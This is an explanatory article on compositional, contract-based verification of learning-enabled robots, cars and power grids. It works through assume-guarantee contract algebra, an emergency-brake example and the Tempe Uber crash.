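# Compositional Verification of Interfaces for the Safety of AI in Robots and Critical Infrastructure

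## What has to be assured, and why the interfaces matter

Compositional verification is a way of proving that a machine is safe by proving properties of its parts. For each module, engineers state what it needs from its neighbours and what it guarantees in return. They check each module separately against its own statement, then prove that the statements together imply that the machine is safe. Researchers first developed the method for digital circuits and embedded software. Over the past decade they have tried to extend it to cars, aircraft, robots and power networks in which some modules are neural networks.

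The interface between two modules is everything that passes between them, such as a distance with its unit, the time it refers to and its possible error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, argues that meaning and information about uncertainty can be lost at each interface. It also argues that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the machine around it behaves safely.

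### A braking car and a power network

In a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, a camera records the road and a perception module turns the image into an estimate, such as "vehicle ahead, 40 metres". A planning module chooses whether to keep going, slow down or stop, and a control module converts that choice into brake and throttle commands. The physical system under control, which engineers call the plant, then responds. The car slows, the gap changes, and the next image differs from the last. This cycle, in which a system's actions change what it senses next, is a closed loop. Simple systems merge some of the steps. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) draws automatic emergency braking as three boxes: a braking controller, the vehicle, and a camera with a deep-learning obstacle detector.

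Errors travel around such a loop. If the perception module estimates the gap at 45 metres when it is 40, the car brakes late and the camera takes its next image from a shorter distance. Whether that matters depends on the car's speed and the strength of its brakes, so nobody can determine how accurate the perception module has to be by examining it alone.

The loop in a power network has the same shape with different contents. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which can inject or absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work. Injecting it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, put a neural network in charge of that choice at each bus,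 or connection point. The network takes in the voltage at its own bus, and at any others it can communicate with, and outputs a reactive-power setpoint. The inverter moves part of the way towards it, the grid responds, and the cycle repeats:

q(t+1) = q(t) + ε(φ(v(t)) − q(t))

v(t+1) = Xq(t+1) + v̂

Here q lists the reactive power at every bus, v lists the voltages, and φ stands for the neural networks. The step size ε lies between 0 and 1, and v̂ is the voltage the grid would have with no reactive power injected. This loop involves hardly any perception, since a meter reads the voltage directly. The planning was done beforehand, by training the networks to imitate the solutions of a slow optimisation program. The matrix X comes from the electrical properties of the lines. It is also an interface, though a physical one, because through it a setpoint at one bus shifts the voltage at others.

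A loop of this kind can escalate out of control, as it did in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how plants that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, and over 50 million people lost electricity. The account does not mention learned controllers, but a learned voltage controller would have to work inside the same loop.

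### Proof against testing

Developers usually gain confidence in a car by driving it, on roads and in simulation, until failures become rare. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience." However long they test, they cover only a sample of the situations the car could encounter.

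Formal verification aims to cover all of a system's behaviours. It starts from a model M, a mathematical description of what the system can do, and a property P, a precise statement of what must always or never happen. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the task as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", and adds a model E of the surroundings where these matter, giving E, M ⊨ P. The verifier returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in the violation (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*).

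In a toy model, the gap to the car ahead takes whole values from 0 to 100 metres, the speed takes whole values from 0 to 30 metres per second, and the brake is on or off. That gives 101 × 31 × 2 = 6,262 states. A program can start from every permitted starting state, follow every possible step, and check whether any path reaches a gap of zero at positive speed. If none does, no behaviour of the model ends in a collision, including those no tester would have thought to try.

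Real gaps and speeds vary continuously, so practical verifiers reason about sets of states or replace a module with a simpler model, called an abstraction. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the module can do. A verification method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the model violates it. Sound abstractions can cause false alarms, because a looser model may allow a crash that the real module could never cause. Soundness also protects only against errors in the reasoning. As Wing points out, the verifier has to take E and P as correct. If the model overstates how well the brakes work, a valid proof can still certify a car that crashes.

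### Why engineers cannot verify the whole machine at once

The number of possible joint states multiplies when modules are connected, so five modules with a thousand states each have up to 10¹⁵ joint states. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, expected the combined model of an autonomous vehicle to be intractable even if every module had a formal description and the learning were ignored. The modules also need different tools. Software model checking (the exhaustive search of the toy example, on a larger scale) suits a control program that runs in discrete steps, while a moving vehicle needs methods for continuous motion.

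Camera images are also hard to specify, because nobody has simple inequalities that describe the set of images showing a pedestrian. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1000×600×3) values, a number with more than four million digits. Size alone would not prevent verification, since two inequalities describe all the distances between 20 and 30 metres, even though there are infinitely many.

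The environment is nearly as hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues give the example of rush-hour traffic in a city, where it may be impossible even to list the variables a model should contain. The traditional remedy is a loose model that permits more than can really happen, but they expect it to produce so many spurious errors here that verification becomes useless.

Even if a team completed a whole-system proof, it would hold for only one set of network weights. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), whose *ScenicProver* is a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, note that just fine-tuning one component can invalidate all earlier analysis. Developers retrain perception networks whenever new data arrive, so the proof could be out of date before anyone finished it. Eight years after the 2018 paper, Zheng and colleagues still call constructing and verifying a faithful model of the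 complete system "generally intractable".

### What learned components add

Some of these problems would arise in any large control system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulties specific to neural networks: they lack formal specifications, they are very large, and small changes in their environment can disrupt them.

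The missing specification is probably the deepest of these problems. A programmer can define a correct sorting routine in a line or two. For a network that finds pedestrians, developers have only images that people have labelled, and a verifier cannot check a requirement that the network match the labels people would give to images not yet taken. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle instead. "Keep at least this distance from any object while moving" is easy to state and mentions no learned component. However, the team training the network still needs to know what the requirement on the vehicle means for the network.

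The 2018 paper notes that verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case effort of every known method grows explosively with the size of the network. Vision networks have millions, sometimes billions, of parameters. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues found in 2023 that the available tools scaled only to networks of modest size and covered only part of the input space.

Wing recalls an experiment in which graffiti on a stop sign led a classifier to label it as something else. Less contrived changes in the surroundings, such as a shift in the light, can also degrade a network that scored well in testing. A guarantee about a network therefore has to include the conditions in which the network works. Wing suggests writing the data into the verification task as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the inputs on which the property P should hold. She cautions that whoever describes the unseen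 data may rely on the same assumptions that went into building the network, so D needs its own check, for instance by statistical methods.

### The 2018 proposal

Compositional verification divides a system into parts and checks each part separately. Vin and colleagues divide a braking car into perception, control and actuation, with a contract for each. Perception must report a distance accurate to within a stated bound. The controller must brake fully if that distance falls below a danger threshold, which depends on speed. Under full braking, the car must lose speed by at least a known amount. If the threshold leaves enough room for the perception error and for braking, the car stays clear of the one ahead. Engineers can prove the controller's contract outright, because it does not depend on the weather or the road, and can measure the braking separately. After retraining the perception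 network, they need to re-check only its contract. Nautilus compares the reasoning to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can stay legal by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu gave an early statement of this idea for deep networks in a 2018 white paper. In their example, a car approaches a traffic light, and the property to verify is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the light is red. They split the system into two parts, each with its own contract. The first part is the braking system and the vehicle, and its contract is that the car stops within three seconds if the *reported class* is red. The second is the neural network, whose contract has to connect the image to the reported class. If each part meets its contract and the two contracts together imply the property, the whole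 system has the property, and nobody has to build a combined model to show it.

The network's contract is the difficult half. The authors group training images that lie close together and share a label, and draw a region around each group with a centre c and a radius r. A solver then tries to prove that every input x in the region receives the centre's label:

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c)

The union of all the statements that the solver manages to prove becomes the contract.

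They had already tried the technique on a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden nodes. From 2,662,704 labelled inputs, they obtained 177 regions with proofs about the network's advisories. The proofs ruled out every wrong advisory in 125 of the regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

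These are real proofs, but they cover networks that take in five numbers, such as distance and heading. The traffic-light car remained an illustration, and no image network was verified. The authors also acknowledge a gap in the example's logic, since the property covers every red light while the network's contract covers only images inside proved regions. They call the evidence conditional and propose run-time guards that send the car into a fail-safe action when an image falls outside those regions. Whether this is practical depends on how often that would happen. Distance between images is a poor guide to what they show, and the same red light at dusk may lie far from every training image taken at noon.

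The 2023 paper instead analyses the controller and the vehicle without the network and derives the condition that the network's outputs must satisfy for the system to be safe. According to the paper, it is infeasible to prove that a real vision network and its camera together meet this condition, so it suggests monitoring the outputs during operation instead.

### Three claims behind the word "verified"

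A company or paper that calls a system verified may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim to assure is that a component meets its contract. The 177 ACAS Xu regions support this kind of claim, but they do not by themselves show that two aircraft will miss each other. Another claim is that the contracts imply system safety. This is a logical claim, and it can hold even if no network meets the contract assigned to it. The traffic-light example is mostly an argument of this second kind.

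The remaining claim is that the model matches the world. Yuan and colleagues prove that their voltage loop settles to a single equilibrium from any starting point if the networks jointly satisfy a condition on how they respond to voltage and the step size is small enough. The proof uses a linearised version of the power-flow equations and holds active power constant while the loop converges. They claim stability for the full nonlinear equations only near the equilibrium, and leave the size of that region to future work. Their performance results come from simulations of a university campus grid, using operating data from the campus.

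The Iberian blackout had failures of all three kinds, if one reads the grid's rules as contracts. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage and reactive-power control. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) gives the details. Some components broke their contracts. Several conventional generators delivered less than 75% of the reactive power that the operator had requested at critical moments, and some renewable plants had overvoltage protection set below the regulatory limits. Many other renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to active output, so when their output fell they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. These plants seem to have done what their settings required, and the experts' recommendation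 to move to active voltage control suggests that the rules themselves were not enough to keep the grid stable. The distribution operators had no actual production data for generators below 1 megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, so any model that relied on their records could only use estimates for that part of the system.

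## Writing a contract for each interface

Grid codes and supplier data sheets state duties in prose, which a verifier cannot use. Contract theory instead expresses them as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a complete history of every variable at an interface. For a braking car, it includes the true gap, the reported gap and the brake command at every moment of a trip.

A contract is a pair (A, G) of such sets. The assumption A contains the histories in which the module's surroundings are as the module needs them. The guarantee G contains the histories in which the module does its job. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, treat a component M as the set of behaviours it can produce. The component satisfies the contract if

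M ∩ A ⊆ G

so the guarantee has to cover everything the component can do in acceptable surroundings. Take the contract (daylight, distance error at most 2 metres). A perception module with errors of up to 1.5 metres by day and 10 metres at night satisfies it, because the night-time behaviours lie outside A.

Rearranging the condition gives M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is everything outside A. The set G ∪ ¬A is the saturated form of the guarantee, the largest set of behaviours a component can have without breaking the contract. In the example it is "the error is at most 2 metres, or it is not daylight". Guarantees that are worded differently but require the same of the module have the same saturated form. For instance, the guarantee could be written as "it is daylight and the error is at most 2 metres", which is a smaller set but requires nothing more of the module.

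Nuzzo (2024), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, calls a contract compatible if A is not empty and consistent if G is not empty. Compatibility means that some environment suits the module. It matters most when modules have to work side by side. For example, if a colour camera needs at least 1,000 lux of light and an infrared camera needs less than 10, no environment suits both. A guarantee that the reported distance is always below 20 metres and always above 30 would be inconsistent. It is best to check consistency before saturating, since saturation adds everything outside A to G and can hide an empty guarantee.

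Engineers can swap one module for another if the new module's contract refines the old one. With both contracts saturated, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′. For example, a contract that assumes daylight or dusk and guarantees an error of at most 1 metre refines the daylight contract, which allows 2 metres, so any module that satisfies the new contract can replace the old module. Greater accuracy is not enough if the new contract assumes more. A retrained network with an error of only half a metre does not meet the condition if it needs a clean lens and the old module did not.

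### Where the theory comes from

Westman and Nyberg (2018) trace contracts back to the pre- and postconditions of software. Under such a contract, if the inputs satisfy the precondition when a program calls a function, the result must satisfy the postcondition when the function returns. A brake controller keeps exchanging messages with its surroundings and never returns, so its contract has to cover the whole history of those messages.

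Researchers in model checking ran into the same problem when they checked one component alone. By default they let its environment do anything, which is too pessimistic because the component may fail only in situations that its real neighbours never create. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they state an assumption about the environment and then check that the neighbours fulfil it. Interface automata later applied this idea to the order in which components call one another. In that theory, two components are compatible if at least one environment lets them work together.

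Benveniste and his co-authors developed the theory in a European project called SPEEDS, partly to address a commercial problem. Car and aircraft manufacturers were buying whole subsystems from suppliers and discovering errors only when they put the parts together. The theory was meant to separate the suppliers' responsibilities precisely. Because it works with sets of histories, it covers timing, faults and continuous motion as well as software. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) later brought the competing versions under one mathematical theory.

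In the 2007 report, one component can also have several contracts. Its example is a control unit with a monitoring unit behind it. One contract describes the normal output and assumes that the control unit is healthy. The other rules out a dangerous output and assumes that the monitoring unit is healthy. To combine saturated contracts, one takes the union of their assumptions and the intersection of their guarantees. The combined contract then assumes only that the two units never fail together.

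### Contracts in temporal logic

Nobody can list a set of infinite histories, so engineers describe it with a formula. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, among them □ ("at every step from now on"), ◇ ("at some step from now on") and ○ ("at the next step"). Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, use it to write contracts for an emergency brake. One guarantee of their supervisor module is

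□(URG ∧ ¬WRN ⇒ ○STP)

The situation is urgent (URG) when an obstacle is at most 10 metres away, and a warning (WRN) when it is between 10 and 15 metres away. At every step, if URG holds and WRN does not, the next mode is "stopped" (STP). The vehicle's contract guarantees that the speed v at the next step is always within half a metre per second of the commanded speed u, written □(u − ½ ≤ ○v ≤ u + ½).

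GR(1) is a restricted form of the logic that keeps the formulas manageable for a computer. Each assumption or guarantee consists of conditions on the start, conditions on every step, and conditions that must hold again and again forever. Narter and colleagues took the two distance thresholds from an earlier study and chose the other numbers for illustration. Their contracts start from a measured distance, and no contract covers the module that measures it.

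Signal temporal logic adds numerical conditions and time windows. For example, ◇[0, 0.2] b means that b becomes true within 0.2 seconds. This suits physical systems, where a correct brake command can still come too late. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses this logic for networks of coupled subsystems.

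### What the interface has to fix

Suppose a perception module sends a planner the message "pedestrian, 14". Even if 14 is within the permitted range, the planner cannot safely use it, because the distance could be in metres or feet, and the module could have measured it from the camera or from the front bumper, which may be 2 metres further forward.

The age of the data also matters, because a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second is 4 metres closer to it than a reading from 0.2 seconds ago indicates. The rate needs its own clause, because if a module sends fresh readings only once a second, the car travels 20 metres between readings.

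Speed is calculated by comparing an object's positions at different times. The interface therefore has to identify each object from one message to the next and define what happens to that identity when the object disappears behind a van or the module reclassifies it.

The contract should also define how uncertainty is expressed. "14 ± 2" could mean a hard bound or one standard deviation. If it means one standard deviation and errors are normally distributed, a controller that treats it as a hard bound would be wrong for about a third of readings.

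Finally, the module needs a way to report that it has no reliable answer. If it can only send detections, an empty list can mean either an empty road or a blinded camera. Zheng and colleagues ask for an explicit "unknown" or degraded status whenever data are missing or the uncertainty exceeds an acceptable bound. They also ask for a list of object classes, the evidence behind each classification, and the operating conditions in which the prediction should remain reliable.

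A planning interface needs similar clauses. A planned path has to include a coordinate frame, a time for each point, an expiry time, and what the controller should do if no new plan arrives before the path expires.

### An emergency brake written out

Let d(t) be the true gap in metres between the front bumper and the nearest object in the car's path, and v(t) the car's speed in metres per second. Each perception message contains a status ("object", "clear" or "unknown"), an estimated gap d̂, the time τ of the image, and the object's identity and class. The brake command b is 1 for full braking and 0 otherwise. The engineers choose or measure the values of the remaining symbols.

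| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Light, weather and speed are within the declared operating conditions. The camera delivers a clear image at least every T₀ seconds. | A message arrives at least every T seconds, and its image is at most δ₁ seconds old on arrival. If the status is "object", then \|d̂ − d(τ)\| ≤ ε. If it is "clear", no object was in the path within D metres at time τ. An object in view keeps its identity and its past positions, even if its class changes. |
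| Control, normal operation | The perception guarantee holds. The speed reading v̂ differs from v by at most ν. | If the status is "object" with d̂ ≤ s(v̂), or the status is "unknown", then b = 1 within δ₂ seconds and stays 1 until the car has stopped. Otherwise b = 0. |
| Control, lost messages | None. | If no message arrives for more than T seconds, then b = 1 within δ₂ seconds and stays 1 until the car has stopped. |
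| Braking | Friction between tyres and road is at least μ, and speed is at most v_max. The command b stays 1 until the car has stopped. | Within δ₃ seconds of b becoming 1, the car decelerates by at least a metres per second squared until it stops. |

The main control clause in signal temporal logic is □((status = object ∧ d̂ ≤ s(v̂)) ⇒ ◇[0, δ₂] b = 1). The threshold s must allow for the delays, the measurement error and the stopping distance. The car as a whole should satisfy □(v > 0 ⇒ d > 0), given a further assumption about how suddenly other road users can stop or step out. Compositional verification checks whether the module contracts imply this property.

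Control has a separate contract for lost messages because its first contract assumes that messages arrive on time. A late message takes the behaviour outside A, where saturation permits anything, so a rule for lost messages in that contract would have no effect. The second contract makes no assumption, so it still applies.

A module that always sends "unknown" would satisfy the perception contract, but the car would never move. The team therefore also needs to limit how often the module may send "unknown" in ordinary driving. This limit will probably have to be statistical, since no perception system can be guaranteed to perform well at every moment.

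### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's recorded data that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, and that the system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

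The fault described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lay between classification and path prediction. The system used an object's class to predict its path. It generally predicted that a "vehicle" in a lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. The system also used an object's past positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored those recorded before the change.

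The system classified the woman as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2 seconds. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the class alternated several times between the two, and at 2.6 seconds it became a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the system predicted a stationary object. When the class stayed the same briefly, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

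Testing the identity clause would have exposed this fault. Under that clause, *an object in view keeps its identity and its past positions, even if its class changes*. Engineers could test this without a dangerous situation by replaying any recording in which an object changes class and checking whether its earlier positions reach the path predictor. The clause on unknown values also applies, because at 5.2 seconds the system could not determine the object's velocity and used zero.

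The car would have had room to stop if it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet (74 metres) away. The system limited its deceleration to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, which gives a calculated stopping distance of about 42 metres. It is less certain that the predictor would have recognised a crossing pedestrian from the positions it had by then. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), but this is the company's own estimate, and Uber had changed much else besides the handling of past positions.

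The crash also involved a false assumption about the safety driver. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried about false alarms, and relied on her to take over. It gave her no alert when that second began. She had been looking down since about 6 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that Uber could review its drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. A contract for the braking function would have listed "the driver is watching the road" as an assumption, and somebody would have had to show that it was true.

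### How contracts go wrong

If the assumption A is empty, so is M ∩ A, and every component satisfies the contract vacuously, even one that does nothing. This mistake is easy to make when the assumption comes from several documents. For a vehicle that drives only at night, one team may require images less than 30 milliseconds old while another specifies a night-time exposure of 40 milliseconds. No image can meet both requirements, so the verifier reports success for any module. Engineers can catch this by having the tool generate one example of a behaviour in A before trusting a proof. An assumption that can hold but rarely does will pass this check, and only data from the road will reveal the problem.

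The opposite mistake is a guarantee that no component can meet. Usually each clause is reasonable on its own, but the clauses conflict. Narter and colleagues found such a conflict in the study from which they adapted their brake, which assumed that urgent conditions would always eventually end and that warnings would too. Both assumptions can hold while urgent conditions and warnings alternate for ever, but then the car has to stay stopped and cannot meet its guarantee to move again and again. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that the road is repeatedly free of both at once. Checking that G is not empty would not have revealed the problem, because many behaviours satisfy the guarantee when traffic is favourable. The component has to meet its guarantee in every environment that A permits, and it cannot choose the environment. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone accordingly distinguish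 the ports that a component controls from those it does not.

Contracts can also fail when two modules each satisfy their own but interpret a shared field differently. For example, perception may report d̂ as the distance from the camera while control interprets it as the distance from the bumper. A tool that combines the contracts matches variables by name, so it reports no conflict. The best protection is to tie each field to a physical quantity with a single definition that both teams share, as the clause |d̂ − d(τ)| ≤ ε does with the true gap d.

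Circular assumptions cause another problem. Kanno and colleagues point out that if two modules each assume the other behaves well, both can break their guarantees, and each is excused because the other broke its own. The system then fails even though neither module has violated its contract, so the rules for composition have to exclude such cases.

### Preserving meaning between representations

Zheng and colleagues address the problem of two modules reading the same field differently by separating structural from semantic compatibility. Structural compatibility means the format and data types match, which ordinary software tools can check. Semantic compatibility means the receiver gets the meaning its guarantee depends on, including uncertainty, relations in space and time, and the conditions under which the data are valid.

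Transformations, the steps that convert one representation into another, are a particular concern. A drone looking for a landing site might turn a camera image into a map of surfaces with probabilities, then into statements such as "this area is clear", which it uses in later reasoning. Suppose the conversion labels an area clear whenever no person is detected with a probability above 70%. A person detected at 60% is then dropped from the model, and every later step reasons correctly from the false premise that the site is empty. The output still has the right format at every step. Uber's system made the same kind of error when it treated an object of undetermined velocity as stationary.

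The agenda therefore calls for verifying each transformation separately against an explicit statement of what it must preserve. These transformations include converting written requirements into formulas and formulas into runtime monitors. Teams would also version contracts together with the model, the training data and the operating conditions, and independently check any contract drafted by a language model.

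Zheng and colleagues do not regard a written contract as a guarantee by itself. For a learned module, the contract records the conditions in which the module should work and the properties its outputs should have, possibly as probabilities. Evidence that the module meets the contract has to come from elsewhere. They describe scalable assurance across such interfaces as an open research problem. For now, their list can help engineers find a missing clause, as in Tempe, more readily than it can help them prove that a camera pipeline preserves everything the planner needs.

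## Proving that the contracts add up to a safe system

Once each module of the braking car has a contract, engineers have to prove that the contracts together keep the car from hitting anything. For a single stationary obstacle, the proof is a short calculation.

### The emergency brake in numbers

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop. The team also wants 3 metres to spare, so the brakes have to take hold while the car is still at least 28 metres away.

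The controller does not know the true distance, and it needs time to act. The distance it receives may be up to 2 metres too long. A new message arrives every 0.05 seconds, in which the car travels 1 metre. The age of the image, the controller's reaction time and the response time of the brakes add up to 0.1 seconds, or another 2 metres. The controller therefore has to brake at a measured distance of

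s = 25 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 33 metres

The general formula is s(v) = v²/2a + ε + v(T + δ) + c, where c is the clearance, δ is the sum of the three delays, and the other symbols are as defined in the contracts.

In the worst case, perception reports slightly more than 33 metres when the true gap is slightly more than 31 metres, and the controller correctly does nothing. The camera takes the next image at 30 metres. Perception can then report at most 32 metres, so the controller brakes. The brakes take hold at 28 metres and the car stops 3 metres from the obstacle.

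The same numbers determine other clauses. A "clear" message has to rule out any object within 31 metres, because the car may travel 3 metres before it can act on the next message. A lost message adds no distance, because the controller starts braking when the message was due. If the speedometer can be wrong by half a metre per second, the controller has to treat a reading of 20 as 20.5, which raises the threshold to 34.3 metres.

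Now suppose the perception error grows to 6 metres, perhaps in fog, and nobody changes the threshold. Perception can report slightly more than 33 metres when the true gap is 27. The camera takes the next image at 26 metres, and the brakes take hold at 24. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s. The controller and the brakes both met their contracts. If fog was within the declared operating conditions, perception broke its contract. Otherwise, the car was driving outside the conditions that the proof covers.

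### Composing contracts

The sum works because each module's guarantee supplies what another module assumes. Composition is the general form of this step. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the formula for two saturated contracts:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is the intersection of the two guarantees, because the combined system has to satisfy both. The combined assumption is the intersection of the two assumptions, plus every history that the combined guarantee excludes.

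A simplified version of the brake illustrates the widening. Perception assumes daylight and guarantees an error of at most 2 metres. Control assumes an error of at most 2 metres and guarantees braking in time. The intersection of the assumptions is "daylight, and an error of at most 2 metres", which is too strong because the world outside the car does not control the error. A daylight history with a 6-metre error violates perception's guarantee, so a correct perception module never produces it and the combined assumption does not have to exclude it. At night, perception's contract permits a 6-metre error, so the assumption still has to exclude the night. The combined system therefore needs only daylight from its environment.

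The engineers then check that the combined contract refines the contract for the whole car. They do not have to repeat this check when they retrain or replace a module if its new contract refines the old one, because composition preserves refinement.

### The contract of a missing module

Often a team has most of a system and needs one more module. The quotient is the weakest contract that this module can satisfy while still making the whole system meet its specification. If C = (A, G) is the contract for the whole and C′ = (A′, G′) is the contract for the parts that already exist, Incer and his co-authors give it as

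C / C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

The missing module may assume everything the system assumes, and also that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must ensure that the system's guarantee holds and that everything the existing parts assume is true.

Suppose the brake's controller has a fixed threshold of 33 metres, and its contract refers only to reported distances and assumes nothing about their accuracy. The quotient for perception is then looser than the 2-metre clause. It requires only that a reading of 33 metres or less arrives early enough for the brakes to take hold by 28 metres, so an error of 50 metres does no harm when the obstacle is 300 metres away.

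Engineers tend to forget the term A′, the needs of the neighbours. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, studied the consequences on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to cross 12 metres of open floor and stop at a dock while keeping 0.40 metres away from a worker who walked across its path. Perception, localisation and the drive were fixed, and a language model had to supply the local controller, which turns a planned path into speed and turning commands.

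Each of the fixed modules works only if the robot does not turn too fast. For example, perception may overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 metres, but this limit holds only while the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second. Faster turns misalign the camera image and the laser scan. The quotient includes all of these turning limits, whereas a requirement that describes only the mission omits them.

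The language model failed to write an acceptable controller under any of the requirements it was given, so it chose from 384 designs. Twelve of them met the requirement derived from the quotient, and all twelve were safe even when the other modules performed as badly as their contracts allow. Of the 112 designs that met the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe.

One of the 88 unsafe designs kept the worker safe in all 30 standard simulated runs, so ordinary testing did not distinguish it from a safe design. Damera and colleagues then searched for a difficult situation near the limits of the other modules' contracts. In that situation, the design violated the required clearance in 6 of 22 runs, with a closest distance of 0.14 metres from the worker. Because they chose the situation for its difficulty, 6 in 22 is not an estimate of how often the design would fail in normal use.

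One controller spins at 1.2 radians per second before it docks, faster than localisation can tolerate. It passed every test of the mission-only requirement, but in all nine simulated runs the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock while its position estimate showed that it had arrived.

The derived requirement also rejects some safe designs. A controller cannot observe the true distance to a person, so the researchers had to strengthen the quotient into conditions on signals that the controller receives. In an earlier round with 288 simpler designs, the quotient admitted exactly the 24 safe ones, but the strengthened version admitted only 12 of them. When the researchers allowed perception data to be 0.8 seconds old instead of 0.4, 12 designs were still safe, but the strengthened version admitted none.

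A quotient can also be impossible to implement. It describes a set of histories, and the algebra allows it to require a module to react to something that has not happened yet. The researchers therefore wrote a controller by hand first, to show that a real program could meet the requirement.

### Modules that rely on each other

In many systems, two modules each need the other to work. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives an example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of safety-critical computers. The computers need a list of the group's members to keep their clocks synchronised, and they need synchronised clocks to work out that list.

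Suppose module 1 guarantees P₁ if P₂ holds, and module 2 guarantees P₂ if P₁ holds. Rushby shows that the two together may not guarantee either property. For example, let module 1 wait until y = 1 and then set x to 1, and let module 2 wait until x = 1 and then set y to 1. Each module will eventually act if the other does, but if both variables start at 0, both modules wait forever. Two robots at a narrow door can get stuck in the same way if each is programmed to go second.

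The composition formula avoids this mistake. For two contracts like these, it returns an assumption that excludes the histories in which both P₁ and P₂ fail. Nothing outside the two modules can ensure that, so the check against the system's contract fails. However, the check would also fail for pairs of modules that do work together, so engineers need a way to tell the two cases apart.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to show that contracts that rely on each other can guarantee some properties but not others. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable stays at 0, and together they keep both at 0. Each program also ensures that its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other variable does, but when the two run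 together, neither variable ever becomes 1.

A program can break "always 0" only at a particular moment. One of the two programs would have to break it first, while the other variable was still 0, and neither does that. "Eventually 1" can't be broken at any particular moment, because the variable could still become 1 later, so neither program is ever the first to fail. Properties that can only be broken at a definite moment are called safety properties. "The car never hits anything" is a safety property, but "the car eventually reaches its destination" is not.

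For safety properties, circular reasoning becomes valid if each guarantee holds one step longer than its assumption. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, define this precisely. For every n ≥ 0, if the assumption holds in the first n states, the guarantee has to hold in the first n + 1. The proof is then by induction:

1. With n = 0, nothing has to be assumed, so both guarantees hold in the first state. This is the safe start.
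2. If both guarantees hold in the first n states, both assumptions have held for n states, so both guarantees hold in the first n + 1.

Both therefore hold for ever. Clock synchronisation fits this pattern because each round's synchronisation depends on group membership in the previous round, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that.

The contract for the whole car has to assume that the car has enough distance to stop when the braking system starts. If someone switches the system on when the car is doing 20 m/s and is 20 metres from a wall, the car will crash even if every module meets its contract.

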